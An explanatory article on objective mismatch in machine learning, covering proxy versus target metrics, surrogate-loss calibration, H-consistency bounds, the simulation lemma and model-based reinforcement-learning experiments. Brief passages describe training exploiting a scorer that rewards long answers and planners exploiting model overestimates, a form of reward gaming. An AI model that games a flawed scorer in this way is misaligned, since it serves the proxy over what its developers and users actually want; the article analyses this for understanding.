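# Objective Mismatch in Machine Learning: When a Better Proxy Score Does Not Give a Better Result

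## What is objective mismatch?

Objective mismatch arises in machine learning when developers optimise one quantity in the hope that a second will improve, although nothing ensures that it will. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in research on robots and other controlled systems. Their paper, *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes the second metric as "often uncorrelated" with the first. For example, a model may learn to predict how a machine moves and then help to steer it, but better predictions do not necessarily improve the steering. Researchers have since applied the idea to the training of language models.

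The proxy is the quantity that developers optimise or use to choose between models, and the target is the quantity they want to improve. Let θ be a model's parameters (everything in it that training can adjust), P(θ) its proxy score and T(θ) its target score, with higher being better for both. Training searches for the θ with the highest P, but success depends on the value of T at that θ. Another θ may have a much higher T, even if the two scores are correlated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference set of outcomes does not establish that whatever maximises the expected proxy also maximises the expected target.

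### A worked example

Suppose a commuter can take one of two routes to work. Route 1 takes 10 minutes and route 2 takes 11, but she does not know this. She uses a model to predict both times and takes the route with the shorter prediction. The usual score for such predictions is the squared error, which is found by squaring the difference between the predicted and actual times for each route and adding the results.

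| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Squared error | Route taken | Minutes driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 10 | 11 | | | |
| Model A | 10.6 | 10.5 | 0.61 | 2 | 11 |
| Model B | 5 | 20 | 106 | 1 | 10 |

Model A predicts 0.6 minutes too high for one route and 0.5 minutes too low for the other, so its total squared error is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. These errors are in opposite directions and add up to more than the one-minute difference between the routes, so model A ranks the routes in the wrong order. Model B's predictions are off by 5 and 9 minutes. Its total squared error of 25 + 81 = 106 is more than 170 times as large, but it ranks the routes correctly. The decision regret, the loss from acting on a prediction instead of making the best possible choice, is one minute for model A and zero for model B.

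Model A is better if the commuter instead wants to tell a colleague when she will arrive. Its prediction is off by half a minute (10.5 minutes predicted, 11 driven), while model B's is off by five minutes. Squared error is a good guide to this second target, even though it is a poor guide to the first. It therefore makes little sense to call a proxy good or bad without naming its target.

### Why people optimise proxies

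People use a proxy because the target is often hard to optimise, and the most common obstacle is mathematical. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how badly a model is doing, which an algorithm lowers step by step. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* explains that the loss is also called the objective function. To maximise a quantity, you can flip its sign and minimise the result. The standard algorithm, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

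The developers of an image classifier may care about its error rate, but a tiny change to the parameters will almost never switch a label from wrong to right. The error rate therefore stays flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps, and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Developers instead train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe this step as plucking a differentiable loss out of thin air and crossing one's fingers. Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment*, use the term "loss-metric mismatch" for the resulting gap between the training loss and the measure developers care about. They add that some measures, such as the area under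 a precision-recall curve, cannot be broken down into a score for each example because they depend on a whole set of predictions.

In other cases the target is unavailable during training. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the *Deep Learning* textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, notes that developers usually care about performance on test data, which they must not use for training. They instead lower a different cost "in the hope that doing so will improve" the measure they care about. The chapter uses this indirectness to distinguish machine learning from pure optimisation, where lowering the cost is the goal itself.

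Another reason to use a proxy is that the real goal can take more work to measure. Measuring a robot's success at a task requires trials on the robot, whereas computing prediction error requires only recordings. A similar problem arises in medical imaging. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026) studies survival prediction, where a model estimates the time until an event such as a patient's death. Its evaluation measure depends only on whether the model puts patients in the right order, while the standard losses are proper scoring rules, which reward accurate probabilities. Evaluation is resource-intensive when a model learns directly from scans, so it matters how well the loss alone can guide the choice between saved versions of the model.

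Finally, some targets are hard to write down at all. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026) examines this problem in diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators. A person's wish has to become a request, then machine-readable data, then a score, which is then balanced against other scores. Each step can lose information, such as the context, the differences between people, or how one wish affects another. The paper distinguishes the resulting gap from ordinary prediction error. A reward model, which scores outputs in place of a person, may predict its evaluation target very accurately and still lead to unsatisfactory images, because that target left out part of what the user wanted or because the user's preferences have changed.

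### The two problems in the original definition

Lambert and colleagues worked in model-based reinforcement learning. In this field, a policy is a rule for choosing an action based on observations. Each action earns a numerical reward, and the return is the total reward over a run. Researchers often discount the return by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, with γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A world model, also called a dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A planner tries out sequences of actions in the world model and picks the one with the highest predicted return. In the commuter example, the list of predicted times is a small world model, choosing the smaller time is the planning, and the reward is the negative of the number of minutes driven.

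Most world models of this kind predict a probability distribution, and their developers score them by log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened (or of the probability density, for a continuous quantity such as time). A higher score is better. If models A and B each put a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute around every prediction, their log-likelihoods over the two routes are about −2.1 and −54.8. Model A again scores better, but using it still leads the commuter to take the slower route.

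With these terms, Lambert and colleagues wrote objective mismatch as two separate optimisation problems that alternate as a system learns:

- Training: choose θ to maximise the sum of log p(s′ | s, a; θ) over all recorded transitions.
- Control: choose the next H actions to maximise the expected sum of r(s, a), as the trained model predicts it.

Here s is a state, a is an action, s′ is the state that followed and r is the reward. The reward appears only in the second problem. The first problem gives equal weight to a transition that determines whether the task succeeds and one that the controller will never encounter again. The two problems share only the parameters θ, so improving on the first does not guarantee improvement on the second. In simulated control tasks, the same researchers found that higher log-likelihood did not always come with higher reward.

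### What "uncorrelated" refers to

In the definition, "often uncorrelated" could refer to ordinary correlation or rank correlation. The ordinary correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Rank correlation depends only on order. It is 1 if two measures put a set of models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Rank correlation is more relevant here because developers who use a proxy to choose between models mostly need the order to be right.

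Both numbers describe a particular set of models over a particular range of quality. For example, six models might have proxy scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and target scores of 10, 20, 30, 41, 42 and 40. The rank correlation (by Spearman's formula) is 0.83 across all six, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, but −0.5 among the three with the highest proxy scores. The overall figure is high because of the weak models, since almost any measure can separate broken models from working ones. This proxy is therefore safe to use for weeding out failures, but it is better ignored when picking the best of the three good candidates.

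*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports a similar case in an automated loop for improving the later training of a model with 30 billion parameters. In early rounds, the loop followed an internal development score: it found the weakest subject area, added data for it and kept whatever raised the score. In later rounds, some changes raised the internal score to record highs but left the external target unchanged. The loop then gave less weight to the area that had looked weakest. The internal score for that area fell, but the external target did not get worse. The evidence comes from several tests that each changed one variable, which is better than a single lucky run, but it covers only one model and one pair of measures. The paper concludes that the internal score was not useless, but that it stopped being a reliable guide to what would help once performance passed a certain level.

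A proxy and a target can be uncorrelated among good models but correlated across all models, so readers need to know which models were used to measure the correlation.

### Overfitting, distribution shift and Goodhart's law

Objective mismatch involves a change of measure, unlike overfitting and distribution shift, two better-known problems that are easy to confuse with it. A model overfits when it does well on its training data and worse on new data by the same measure. Developers watch for this with a validation loss, which is the same loss computed on examples that they kept out of training. Under distribution shift, the measure also stays the same but the population changes, as when a model trained on one city's traffic is used in another. In the commuter's case, both scores refer to the same two routes on the same morning, but they rank the models differently.

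A low validation loss therefore does not rule out mismatch. It shows that the proxy score holds up on new data, but not that improving the proxy gives a better result.

Real measurements often mix these effects. Huang and colleagues illustrate loss-metric mismatch with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They plot cross-entropy on the training images beside the error rate and the area under the precision-recall curve on the test images. The curves differ in shape, most visibly for the precision-recall measure. But the cross-entropy curve differs from the other two in both measure and data, so part of the difference in shape may be the ordinary gap between training and test performance, which they discuss as a separate difficulty. Computing all three measures on the same images would give a cleaner comparison.

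Distribution shift can make a mismatch worse, because a proxy may track its target well on familiar cases and badly on unfamiliar ones. But a mismatch can also occur without distribution shift. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that rewards long answers without properly checking whether they are correct. Further training can make a model wordier, a selection step can keep the wordier of several answers, and an automatic prompt search can add an instruction to elaborate. All three methods can exploit an error the scorer already made on ordinary answers, without moving far from those answers.

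Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A proxy that tracks the target at first may stop tracking it when it is strongly optimised. Objective mismatch is a related but wider idea, because the proxy and target can disagree even before anyone optimises the proxy.

### From management to machine learning

The worry is older than machine learning. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updated an essay on organisations that he had first published in 1975. He argued that people, like most organisms, find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that this way of rewarding people is sometimes sensible, because modern organisations frequently have to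 serve two contradictory goals at once. Their objection also applies to some extent outside management, since a gap between what is rewarded and what is hoped for does not by itself prove that somebody has made a mistake. The comparison with machine learning is limited, however, because Kerr's employees know what the reward is and respond to it, whereas gradient descent adjusts a model to reduce the loss without any such knowledge.

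Control engineers reached a closer version of the idea around 1990. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, recalls that from 1965 until the late 1980s, engineers usually estimated a model of a system by the best method available, then designed a controller as if the model were the real system. An exact model is the best one for every use, but Gevers argues that once engineers accepted that their models were approximations, the quality of a model had to depend on what it was for.

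His illustration uses transfer functions, which describe how a system's output responds to its input. The true system is 1/(s + 1), where s is now the variable of the transfer function and no longer a state. It behaves like a leaky tank, whose level rises under a constant inflow and then settles. The model is 1/s, a tank without a leak, whose level would rise forever. This model describes the real tank very badly. But adding a controller that measures the level and corrects it with strength K turns the two systems into K/(s + 1 + K) and K/(s + K), which are nearly the same when K is large. With K = 100, a target level of 1 produces 0.99 in the true system and 1 in the model. The model therefore works well for designing this controller, though it would be bad at predicting what happens when the controller is off. A lecture slide from Linköping University says that models "may be bad" but "need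 to be reliable in certain frequency regions". The research area that grew from this is called identification for control. Gevers cites an estimate that it produced about 1,500 papers between a plenary lecture in 1991 and another in 2003.

Lambert and colleagues studied the problem in learned neural-network models in their 2020 paper, which they presented at the second Conference on Learning for Dynamics and Control. They traced it to assumptions inherited from older engineering practice, in which engineers gather plenty of data from every part of a system's range and fit one model that is accurate everywhere. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, aims to use few trials, and those trials cluster around the task the system is learning.

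Three years later, two of the four authors applied the term to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models, in a position paper, *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023). In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's judgements of which answers are better, and then train the language model to raise the reward model's score. Lambert and Calandra count three decoupled parts in RLHF, one more than in the control problem: the reward model, the language model and the evaluations used to judge the result. In a later lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy". Researchers in control can compare a proxy with the true reward from the environment, but RLHF has no such reward, so its developers must check one imperfect measure against others.

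## When does a better proxy score guarantee a better result?

In the commuter example, a good enough proxy score guarantees the right decision. A model can rank the routes in the wrong order only if its two errors add up to at least one minute, the difference between the routes. The smallest squared error that allows this is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so any model with a squared error below 0.5 leads the commuter to the faster route. Model A's squared error was 0.61, just above this limit. If the routes differed by ten minutes, the limit would be 50.

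Researchers have proved comparable guarantees for classification and for control. Another simple condition applies to almost any proxy and target, but it covers only a single small step of training. All these results depend on assumptions that ordinary training often fails to meet.

### Surrogate losses in classification

Suppose a classifier labels each input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of a score f(x). The margin is the true label times the score, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The target is the error rate, and one common surrogate for it is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1.

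Let R(f) be the model's error rate over the whole population of inputs, and let R* be the lowest error rate that any function could achieve. R* is above zero if the same input can occur with either label. Let Rφ(f) and Rφ* be the corresponding averages for a surrogate loss φ. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that for every function f and every distribution of the data,

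ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*

where ψ is a function that depends only on φ. The left side contains the excess error rate and the right side is the excess surrogate loss. If ψ(t) is above zero for every t above zero, then driving the excess surrogate loss to zero also drives the excess error rate to zero. Losses with this property are called classification-calibrated.

For the hinge loss, ψ(t) = t, so the excess error rate can never be larger than the excess hinge loss. To see why, take a single input whose label is +1 with probability q = 0.8. For a score s between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 + s), which simplifies to 1 − (2q − 1)s, or 1 − 0.6s. The best score is 1, with an expected loss of 0.4. A model that predicts −1, the less likely label, must have a score of zero or less, so its expected loss is at least 1. The mistake therefore adds at least 0.6 to the expected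 hinge loss. It also adds 0.6 to the chance of an error, which rises from 0.2 to 0.8. For other values of q, both differences are |2q − 1|, and averaging over all inputs gives the bound.

Other losses give weaker guarantees. The last column of this table shows the largest possible excess error rate when the excess surrogate loss is 0.01.

| Surrogate loss | Formula (m = margin) | ψ(t) | Excess error rate at most |
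|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | t | 0.01 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | t² | 0.10 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 − √(1 − t²) | 0.14 |

Bartlett and his co-authors also proved that no larger ψ would hold for every distribution. A stronger guarantee needs an assumption about the data, usually that q is rarely close to one half. This is similar to the commuter's case, where a bigger difference between the routes leaves more room for error.

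A convex loss is calibrated if and only if it has a well-defined, negative slope at a margin of zero, and most of the commonly used ones do. A loss can look reasonable and still fail this test. For example, Bartlett and colleagues consider a loss equal to e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones. It falls steadily as the margin grows, but its slope changes abruptly at zero. As a result, the best score is exactly zero whenever q is between one third and two thirds, and a score of zero doesn't show which label is more likely.

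The same question arises for other targets, such as decision regret, for which the SPO+ loss is a surrogate. For some targets, no convex surrogate works. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) proves this for ranking three or more items from pairwise comparisons when each training example contains one comparison. Minimising a convex surrogate is then not guaranteed to produce the right ranking, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the model. If each example contains at least as many comparisons as there are items, developers can solve the problem by fitting the frequencies by least squares.

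### Restricted model classes

Bartlett and his co-authors let f be any measurable function, to study the effect of the surrogate separately from the effects of limited data and limited models. The hinge calculation above relies on this freedom because it picks the best score for each input separately. A linear model cannot set scores separately, because changing its slope changes the score of nearly every input.

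Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, show how much damage this can do even when the inputs are just points on a line. In a version of their example with specific numbers, 45% of the inputs are at x = 0.01 with label +1, and 45% are at x = −0.01 with label −1. The remaining 10% are farther from zero and have the opposite pattern, with 5% at x = 1 labeled −1 and 5% at x = −1 labeled +1.

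| Linear rule | Average hinge loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score = x | 1.091 | 10% |
| Score = −x | 0.909 | 90% |

The second rule has the lowest hinge loss of any linear rule, but it misclassifies nine inputs in ten. The far points have large scores, so misclassifying them produces a large loss. The near points have scores close to zero, so each has a loss of about 1 whether or not the rule classifies it correctly. Rescaling the scores does not help, because every linear rule that classifies the near points correctly has a hinge loss above 1.

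The bound of Bartlett and his co-authors still holds here, but it allows a high error rate. An unrestricted function could label every point correctly with zero hinge loss, so R* and Rφ* are both zero. The bound then guarantees only that the second rule's error rate is at most 0.909, and the rule's actual error rate is 0.9.

The hinge loss does better if the data have a clear gap between the classes. Suppose all inputs are within distance 1 of the origin, and some linear rule leaves only a fraction ν of them on the wrong side of its boundary or within distance M of it. Ben-David and colleagues prove that minimising the hinge loss then gives an error rate of at most (1/M + 1)ν. If ν = 1%, this bound is 3% for M = 0.5, but 101% for M = 0.01, which rules out no error rate. They also prove that no other convex loss has a worst-case guarantee more than about twice as good.

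In their example the best possible classifier was not linear. Cheng and Duchi prove that the problem can persist even when it is. They construct data for which a linear rule is the best of all classifiers, yet the linear rule with the lowest surrogate loss points almost at right angles to it. The guarantee for a calibrated loss holds again if the class contains a function whose scores minimise the surrogate loss at every input, which is a much stronger requirement than containing the best decision boundary.

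Cheng and Duchi's remedy is to collect several labels for each input and train on the majority vote. As the number of labels grows, the vote converges to the likelier label, provided there are no ties. A linear rule can then fit the votes without error, and scaling up its scores brings the surrogate loss towards zero. This leaves the loss unchanged but requires many labels per input, which most datasets do not have.

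### H-consistency bounds

Since 2022, Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong have developed guarantees designed for restricted classes. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, brings many of them together. An H-consistency bound compares a model h with the best model in its own class H, instead of with the best of all functions:

R(h) − R*(H) ≤ g(Rφ(h) − Rφ*(H))

Here R*(H) is the lowest error rate in the class, Rφ*(H) is the lowest surrogate loss in the class, and g is a non-decreasing function. Calibration only describes the limit as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. An H-consistency bound also covers models whose surrogate loss is close to the minimum but hasn't reached it, as is the case for the models developers train in practice.

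In general, both sides of the bound need an extra term called the minimizability gap. This is the difference between two averages: the lowest loss that a single model in H can achieve across all inputs, and the loss that would result from choosing a different model in H for each input. For linear rules and the hinge loss, with no limits on slope or offset, Zhong's general theorem gives

R(h) − R*(H) + M ≤ Rφ(h) − Rφ*(H) + Mφ

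where M is the gap for the error rate and Mφ is the gap for the hinge loss. In the example with points on a line, a separate rule for each point would make both losses zero, so M = 0.1 and Mφ = 0.909. The rule with the lowest hinge loss has no excess hinge loss within its class. Even so, the bound allows it an excess error rate of 0.909 − 0.1 = 0.809, and the true figure is 0.8. Better optimisation could not have helped, because all of the room for error comes from the gaps.

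Developers have no practical way to check this for their own problem. The gap depends on the model class and on the unknown distribution of the data, and Zhong calls it something "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". For ordinary classification losses, however, it is zero when the class is unrestricted. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) adds the case of realizable problems, in which the class contains a model that fits the labels perfectly. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) notes that the gap is never larger than the approximation error, the extra loss that comes from using H instead of all functions, so a class rich enough to make that error small also has a small gap.

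Recent work has focused on how quickly the guarantee improves as the surrogate loss falls. Zhong proves that g behaves like a square root near zero for a broad family of smooth losses, including those commonly used to train neural networks. Halving the guaranteed error therefore requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. In *Beyond Tsybakov*, Mohri and Zhong (2025) obtain rates between square-root and linear when the labels are not too noisy, under a weaker noise condition than earlier work required. *Linear-Core Surrogates* proposes smooth losses with a linear rate, so a smooth loss need not have a square-root rate. A faster rate makes optimisation more worthwhile, but it does not by itself shrink the minimizability gap.

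Some targets have no useful bound of this type. In adversarial classification, a prediction counts as wrong if a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can make it wrong. Zhong shows that the convex losses commonly used for this target have no non-trivial H-consistency bound for most model classes used in practice.

### The simulation lemma in control

In control, the comparable result is the simulation lemma, which limits the difference between the return that a world model predicts for a policy and the return that the policy actually earns. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the usual justification for training world models by log-likelihood. They give this version:

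|predicted return − actual return| ≤ C√ε_m + 2C√ε_π, with C = √2 · γ · R_max / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest size of a single reward. The model error ε_m is an upper limit on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true dynamics and the model in the situations that the data cover. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same. The average divergence here equals the average log-likelihood under the true dynamics minus that under the model, so a better proxy score directly reduces it. The policy divergence ε_π is a similar limit on how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

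Suppose γ is 0.99, rewards are between −1 and 1, the model error is 0.01 and the new policy is the same as the old one. Then C is about 14,000, and the bound is 14,000 × √0.01 = 1,400. But a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a reward of −1 gives −100. Two returns can therefore never differ by more than 200, so a bound of 1,400 holds for any model. The bound falls below 200 only when the model error is under about 0.0002. To get it down to 10, the error would have to be about 0.0000005.

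Part of the problem is that the lemma's standard proof adds a new error at every step without limit, as Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the proof's total reaches 100% after 100 steps and keeps growing. The correct limit after 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Their corrected bound is the tightest possible when error is measured as the total difference in next-state probabilities. For a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state, a standard conversion between the two measures gives a limit of about 175, which is below 200, but not by much.

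Large errors can occur even with a model this accurate. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight using a two-state system, adapted here to the numbers above. The good state gives a reward of 1 at every step, the bad state gives −1, and the system never leaves the state it starts in. The true return from the good state is 100. Suppose the model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of moving permanently from the good state to the bad one. Its KL divergence is only about 0.01, but its predicted return V from the good state satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.99V − 1), which gives V ≈ 0.5.

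A wrong prediction does no harm if the planner still makes the right choice, as it did with model B in the commuter example. But suppose the system also has a safe option that gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, for a total of 10, and the model predicts this correctly. The planner compares 10 with 0.5, takes the safe option and gives up a return of 90. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from planning with the wrong model is at most twice the largest error in predicted return, so a small enough error guarantees a small loss.

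If a model is correct for every state and action, it predicts every return exactly, and the best policy in the model is also the best policy in reality. Wei and colleagues give two reasons why developers cannot rely on achieving this. In complex environments, the model may be unable to represent the true dynamics, so its error may stay above zero even with infinite data. The bound also requires the new policy to stay close to the old one, but training usually aims to improve on the old policy quickly. In the example above, a policy divergence of 0.01 would add another 2,800 to the bound. If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, the KL divergence is infinite, so the bound no longer gives a finite limit.

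Wei and his co-authors also report a theoretical argument for ordinary model learning. A Bayesian planner, which tracks the probability of every plausible model and allows for its own uncertainty when choosing actions, loses nothing by learning from one-step transitions. However, the calculation is generally intractable, so planners usually use a model that they treat as correct.

### A condition for one small step

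The results so far concern how good a model is at the end of training, but we can also ask whether the next step of training on the proxy will improve the target. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score rises with each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. If a training step changes the parameters by δ∇P, where P is the proxy and δ is a small positive number, the target T changes by approximately δ times the dot product ∇T · ∇P. The target therefore improves if the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. Researchers usually report the cosine of this angle, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

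*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the condition with one parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, lowering either loss means increasing θ, so the cosine between the two gradients is 1. At θ = 5, lowering the main loss means increasing θ but lowering the auxiliary loss means decreasing it, so the cosine is −1.

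Suppose training starts at θ = 20 and minimizes only the auxiliary loss, as a proxy for the main loss. The main loss falls from 100 to zero as θ reaches 10. Training then continues towards θ = 0, because the auxiliary loss is still falling, and the main loss climbs back to 100. Too large a step can also raise the main loss where both gradients have the same sign. At θ = 11 they do, but a step to θ = 5.5 raises the main loss from 1 to 20.25.

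Du and his co-authors turned the condition into a training rule that follows the main loss at every step and adds the auxiliary gradient only when the cosine is not negative. They proved that, with small enough steps, this still leads to a local minimum of the main loss, though not necessarily faster. They tested the rule on pairs of image classes. The cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as trimarans and catamarans, and mostly negative for dissimilar pairs, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. For dissimilar classes, training on both tasks at a constant weight gave lower accuracy than training on the main task alone. The rule eventually recovered the lost accuracy, but it began to block the harmful task only around step 15,000. Du and his colleagues suggest that noise in the estimated gradients may be one reason for the delay.

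The rule also requires a usable gradient of the target, which a target such as error rate does not provide. Even when the cosine can be computed, it describes only the current point. A step that makes the target slightly worse can lead to a region where much larger gains are possible, and *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cautions that requiring a positive cosine throughout training may not be optimal.

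### Shared assumptions

To guarantee the best result at the end of training, the best possible proxy score must also give the best possible target score. Calibrated losses meet this requirement when the model is unrestricted, and log-likelihood meets it when the model matches the true dynamics everywhere. The pair θ² and (θ − 10)² does not meet it, even with unlimited data and computing power, because the two functions reach their minimums at different values of θ.

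The model class must also contain the truth, or something very close to it. Otherwise some errors are unavoidable, and the proxy determines which ones remain after training. The linear rule in the example above was wrong on 90% of the inputs because those errors added little hinge loss. Training a world model with limited capacity involves the same kind of trade-off between different parts of its environment.

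A guarantee also requires plenty of data. The classification bounds apply to averages over the whole population, so a developer who has only a sample must add a margin for sampling error. Noise in small samples also makes the angle between two gradients hard to estimate.

Finally, the data must cover the situations that matter for the target. This is hardest to ensure in control, because an improving policy starts to visit states that the old policy rarely reached. The proxy score is an average over the old data, so it can be excellent even when the model is badly wrong in those states.

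Objective mismatch becomes possible, but not certain, when any one of these assumptions fails. How often it occurs in practice has to be measured by experiment.

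## Why can a more accurate world model lead to worse control?

Planning depends mainly on the predictions that distinguish good plans from bad ones. Log-likelihood is averaged over all the recorded data, so it can rise while those predictions get worse. Lambert and colleagues measured this problem in 2020, and four groups published tests of newer kinds of model in 2026.

### The 2020 experiments

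Lambert and colleagues used two standard simulated tasks. In cartpole, a controller pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. In half-cheetah, a two-legged robot must run as fast as it can. They used PETS, a control method that trains neural networks to predict the next state and then plans with them. For cartpole, the planner sampled 400 sequences of 25 actions, kept the 40 with the highest predicted reward, sampled new sequences similar to those 40, and repeated this for five rounds.

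The researchers collected 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models. They measured each model's reward as an average over ten trials, and they measured its log-likelihood on three kinds of data:

- Expert data came from runs with very high rewards.
- On-policy data came from PETS itself, near the end of a run that had solved the task.
- Full-range data covered all the possible states and actions, on an even grid for cartpole and by random sampling for half-cheetah.

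This table shows the correlation between log-likelihood and reward for each kind of data.

| Data used to measure log-likelihood | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Full-range | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.59, means that log-likelihood accounts for only about 35% of the variation in reward (0.59² = 0.35). In cartpole, the correlation was higher when the data were closer to successful runs, and it disappeared on the full grid. In half-cheetah, however, expert data gave the lowest of the three correlations. The researchers link that result to early trials in which the robot got into a position it could not recover from, which split the models into two clusters. Measuring accuracy on expert data is therefore not a reliable fix.

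Noisy rewards could also have produced low correlations. To address this, an online supplement, *mbrl mismatch*, compares the plots with an earlier analysis that did not average over ten episodes. The relationship was just as weak with averaging as without it.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained 50 cartpole models of each type and tested the controller after every epoch, or pass through the training data. For models that predict a probability distribution and were trained on the grid data, reward peaked early and later declined, while validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 epochs. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have missed the best controllers. One warning sign was that the models' error on data from the controller's own runs began to rise before the reward fell, even though their average error over the whole grid was still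 falling. Lambert and colleagues found this encouraging because it suggests that developers could prevent the mismatch in simple tasks.

In the third experiment, the researchers looked for a model that predicted well and controlled badly. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of 180. They then adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, using a search method that tries many small variations and keeps the best ones. The search favoured lower reward and heavily penalised any fall in validation log-likelihood. Reward dropped to 98, measured over five trials, while log-likelihood rose slightly. The two models' plans looked similar except for a spike at one time step.

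The third experiment proves that a real neural network can have a good prediction score and still lead to poor control. Lobel and Parr later proved that the same can happen with a two-state system. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because ordinary training does not involve a search for one.

The study is also limited to two simulated tasks and one algorithm, and the researchers followed training epoch by epoch only in cartpole because larger datasets made this impractical. The results also depend on how log-likelihood is calculated. The main analysis used small batches of randomly chosen transitions, in which a single outlier can dominate the loss. When Lambert and colleagues instead used batches of consecutive steps from the same trajectory, the correlation with reward rose slightly in cartpole. The relationship also became tighter in half-cheetah,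 and bigger batches explained only part of that improvement. Some of the mismatch in the table therefore comes from a poor choice of prediction score, which a developer could change while still training the model to predict.

### How better predictions can mislead a planner

One cause is limited capacity. Suppose a push of strength u moves a cart u metres on carpet and 3u metres on ice. The task takes place on carpet, but 90% of the recorded pushes took place on ice. The model has a single parameter b and predicts a movement of b × u on both surfaces. If all the recorded pushes had a strength of 1, the average squared error is lowest at b = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8, where it equals 0.36. Setting b = 1 would be right for the task but would raise the average error to 3.6. With b = 2.8, a planner trying to move the cart one metre on carpet chooses a strength of 1/2.8 and moves it only 36 centimetres.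 Planning again after each push would gradually correct this, just as feedback made up for the bad model of the leaky tank in Gevers's example.

Neural networks have far more parameters, but irrelevant data can still slow their learning. In cartpole, Lambert and colleagues began training with 200 to 20,000 transitions from random actions, and the controller learned more slowly when the set contained more irrelevant data. This was one reason they proposed giving more weight to transitions near a successful trajectory.

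Another cause is that small errors can build up over a plan. Suppose a quantity stays constant in reality. Model C predicts that it will grow by 2% at each step, while model D alternates between predictions that are 2% too high and 2% too low. Both models have the same squared error on one-step predictions. But after 24 steps, model C's prediction is 61% too high, because 1.02²⁴ = 1.61, while model D's is only 0.5% too low. A planner that looks 24 steps ahead would therefore get very different results from two models with the same one-step score. Accumulated errors can also take a model into states that the real system never reaches, where it has no training data and its errors may grow even faster.

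The planner's search can also cause problems, because it picks the plan with the highest predicted return, even if that prediction is a large overestimate. Suppose it compares 400 plans. The best plan has a true return of 50, and another plan ends in a crash and has a true return of 0. Model E overestimates every plan by 5, so its average squared error is 25. Model F predicts 399 of the plans exactly but predicts a return of 60 for the crash plan, so its average squared error is 60²/400 = 9. Model F is more accurate on average, yet it leads the planner to choose the crash. With model E, the planner chooses the best plan, because adding 5 to every return doesn't change their order.

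A planner selects plans with high predicted returns, and a prediction may be high because the model greatly overestimates the return. Researchers call this model exploitation. A wider search compares more plans, so it is more likely to include one with a large overestimate. *Mismatched No More*, a paper on training the model and the policy together, points out that a policy may instead act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

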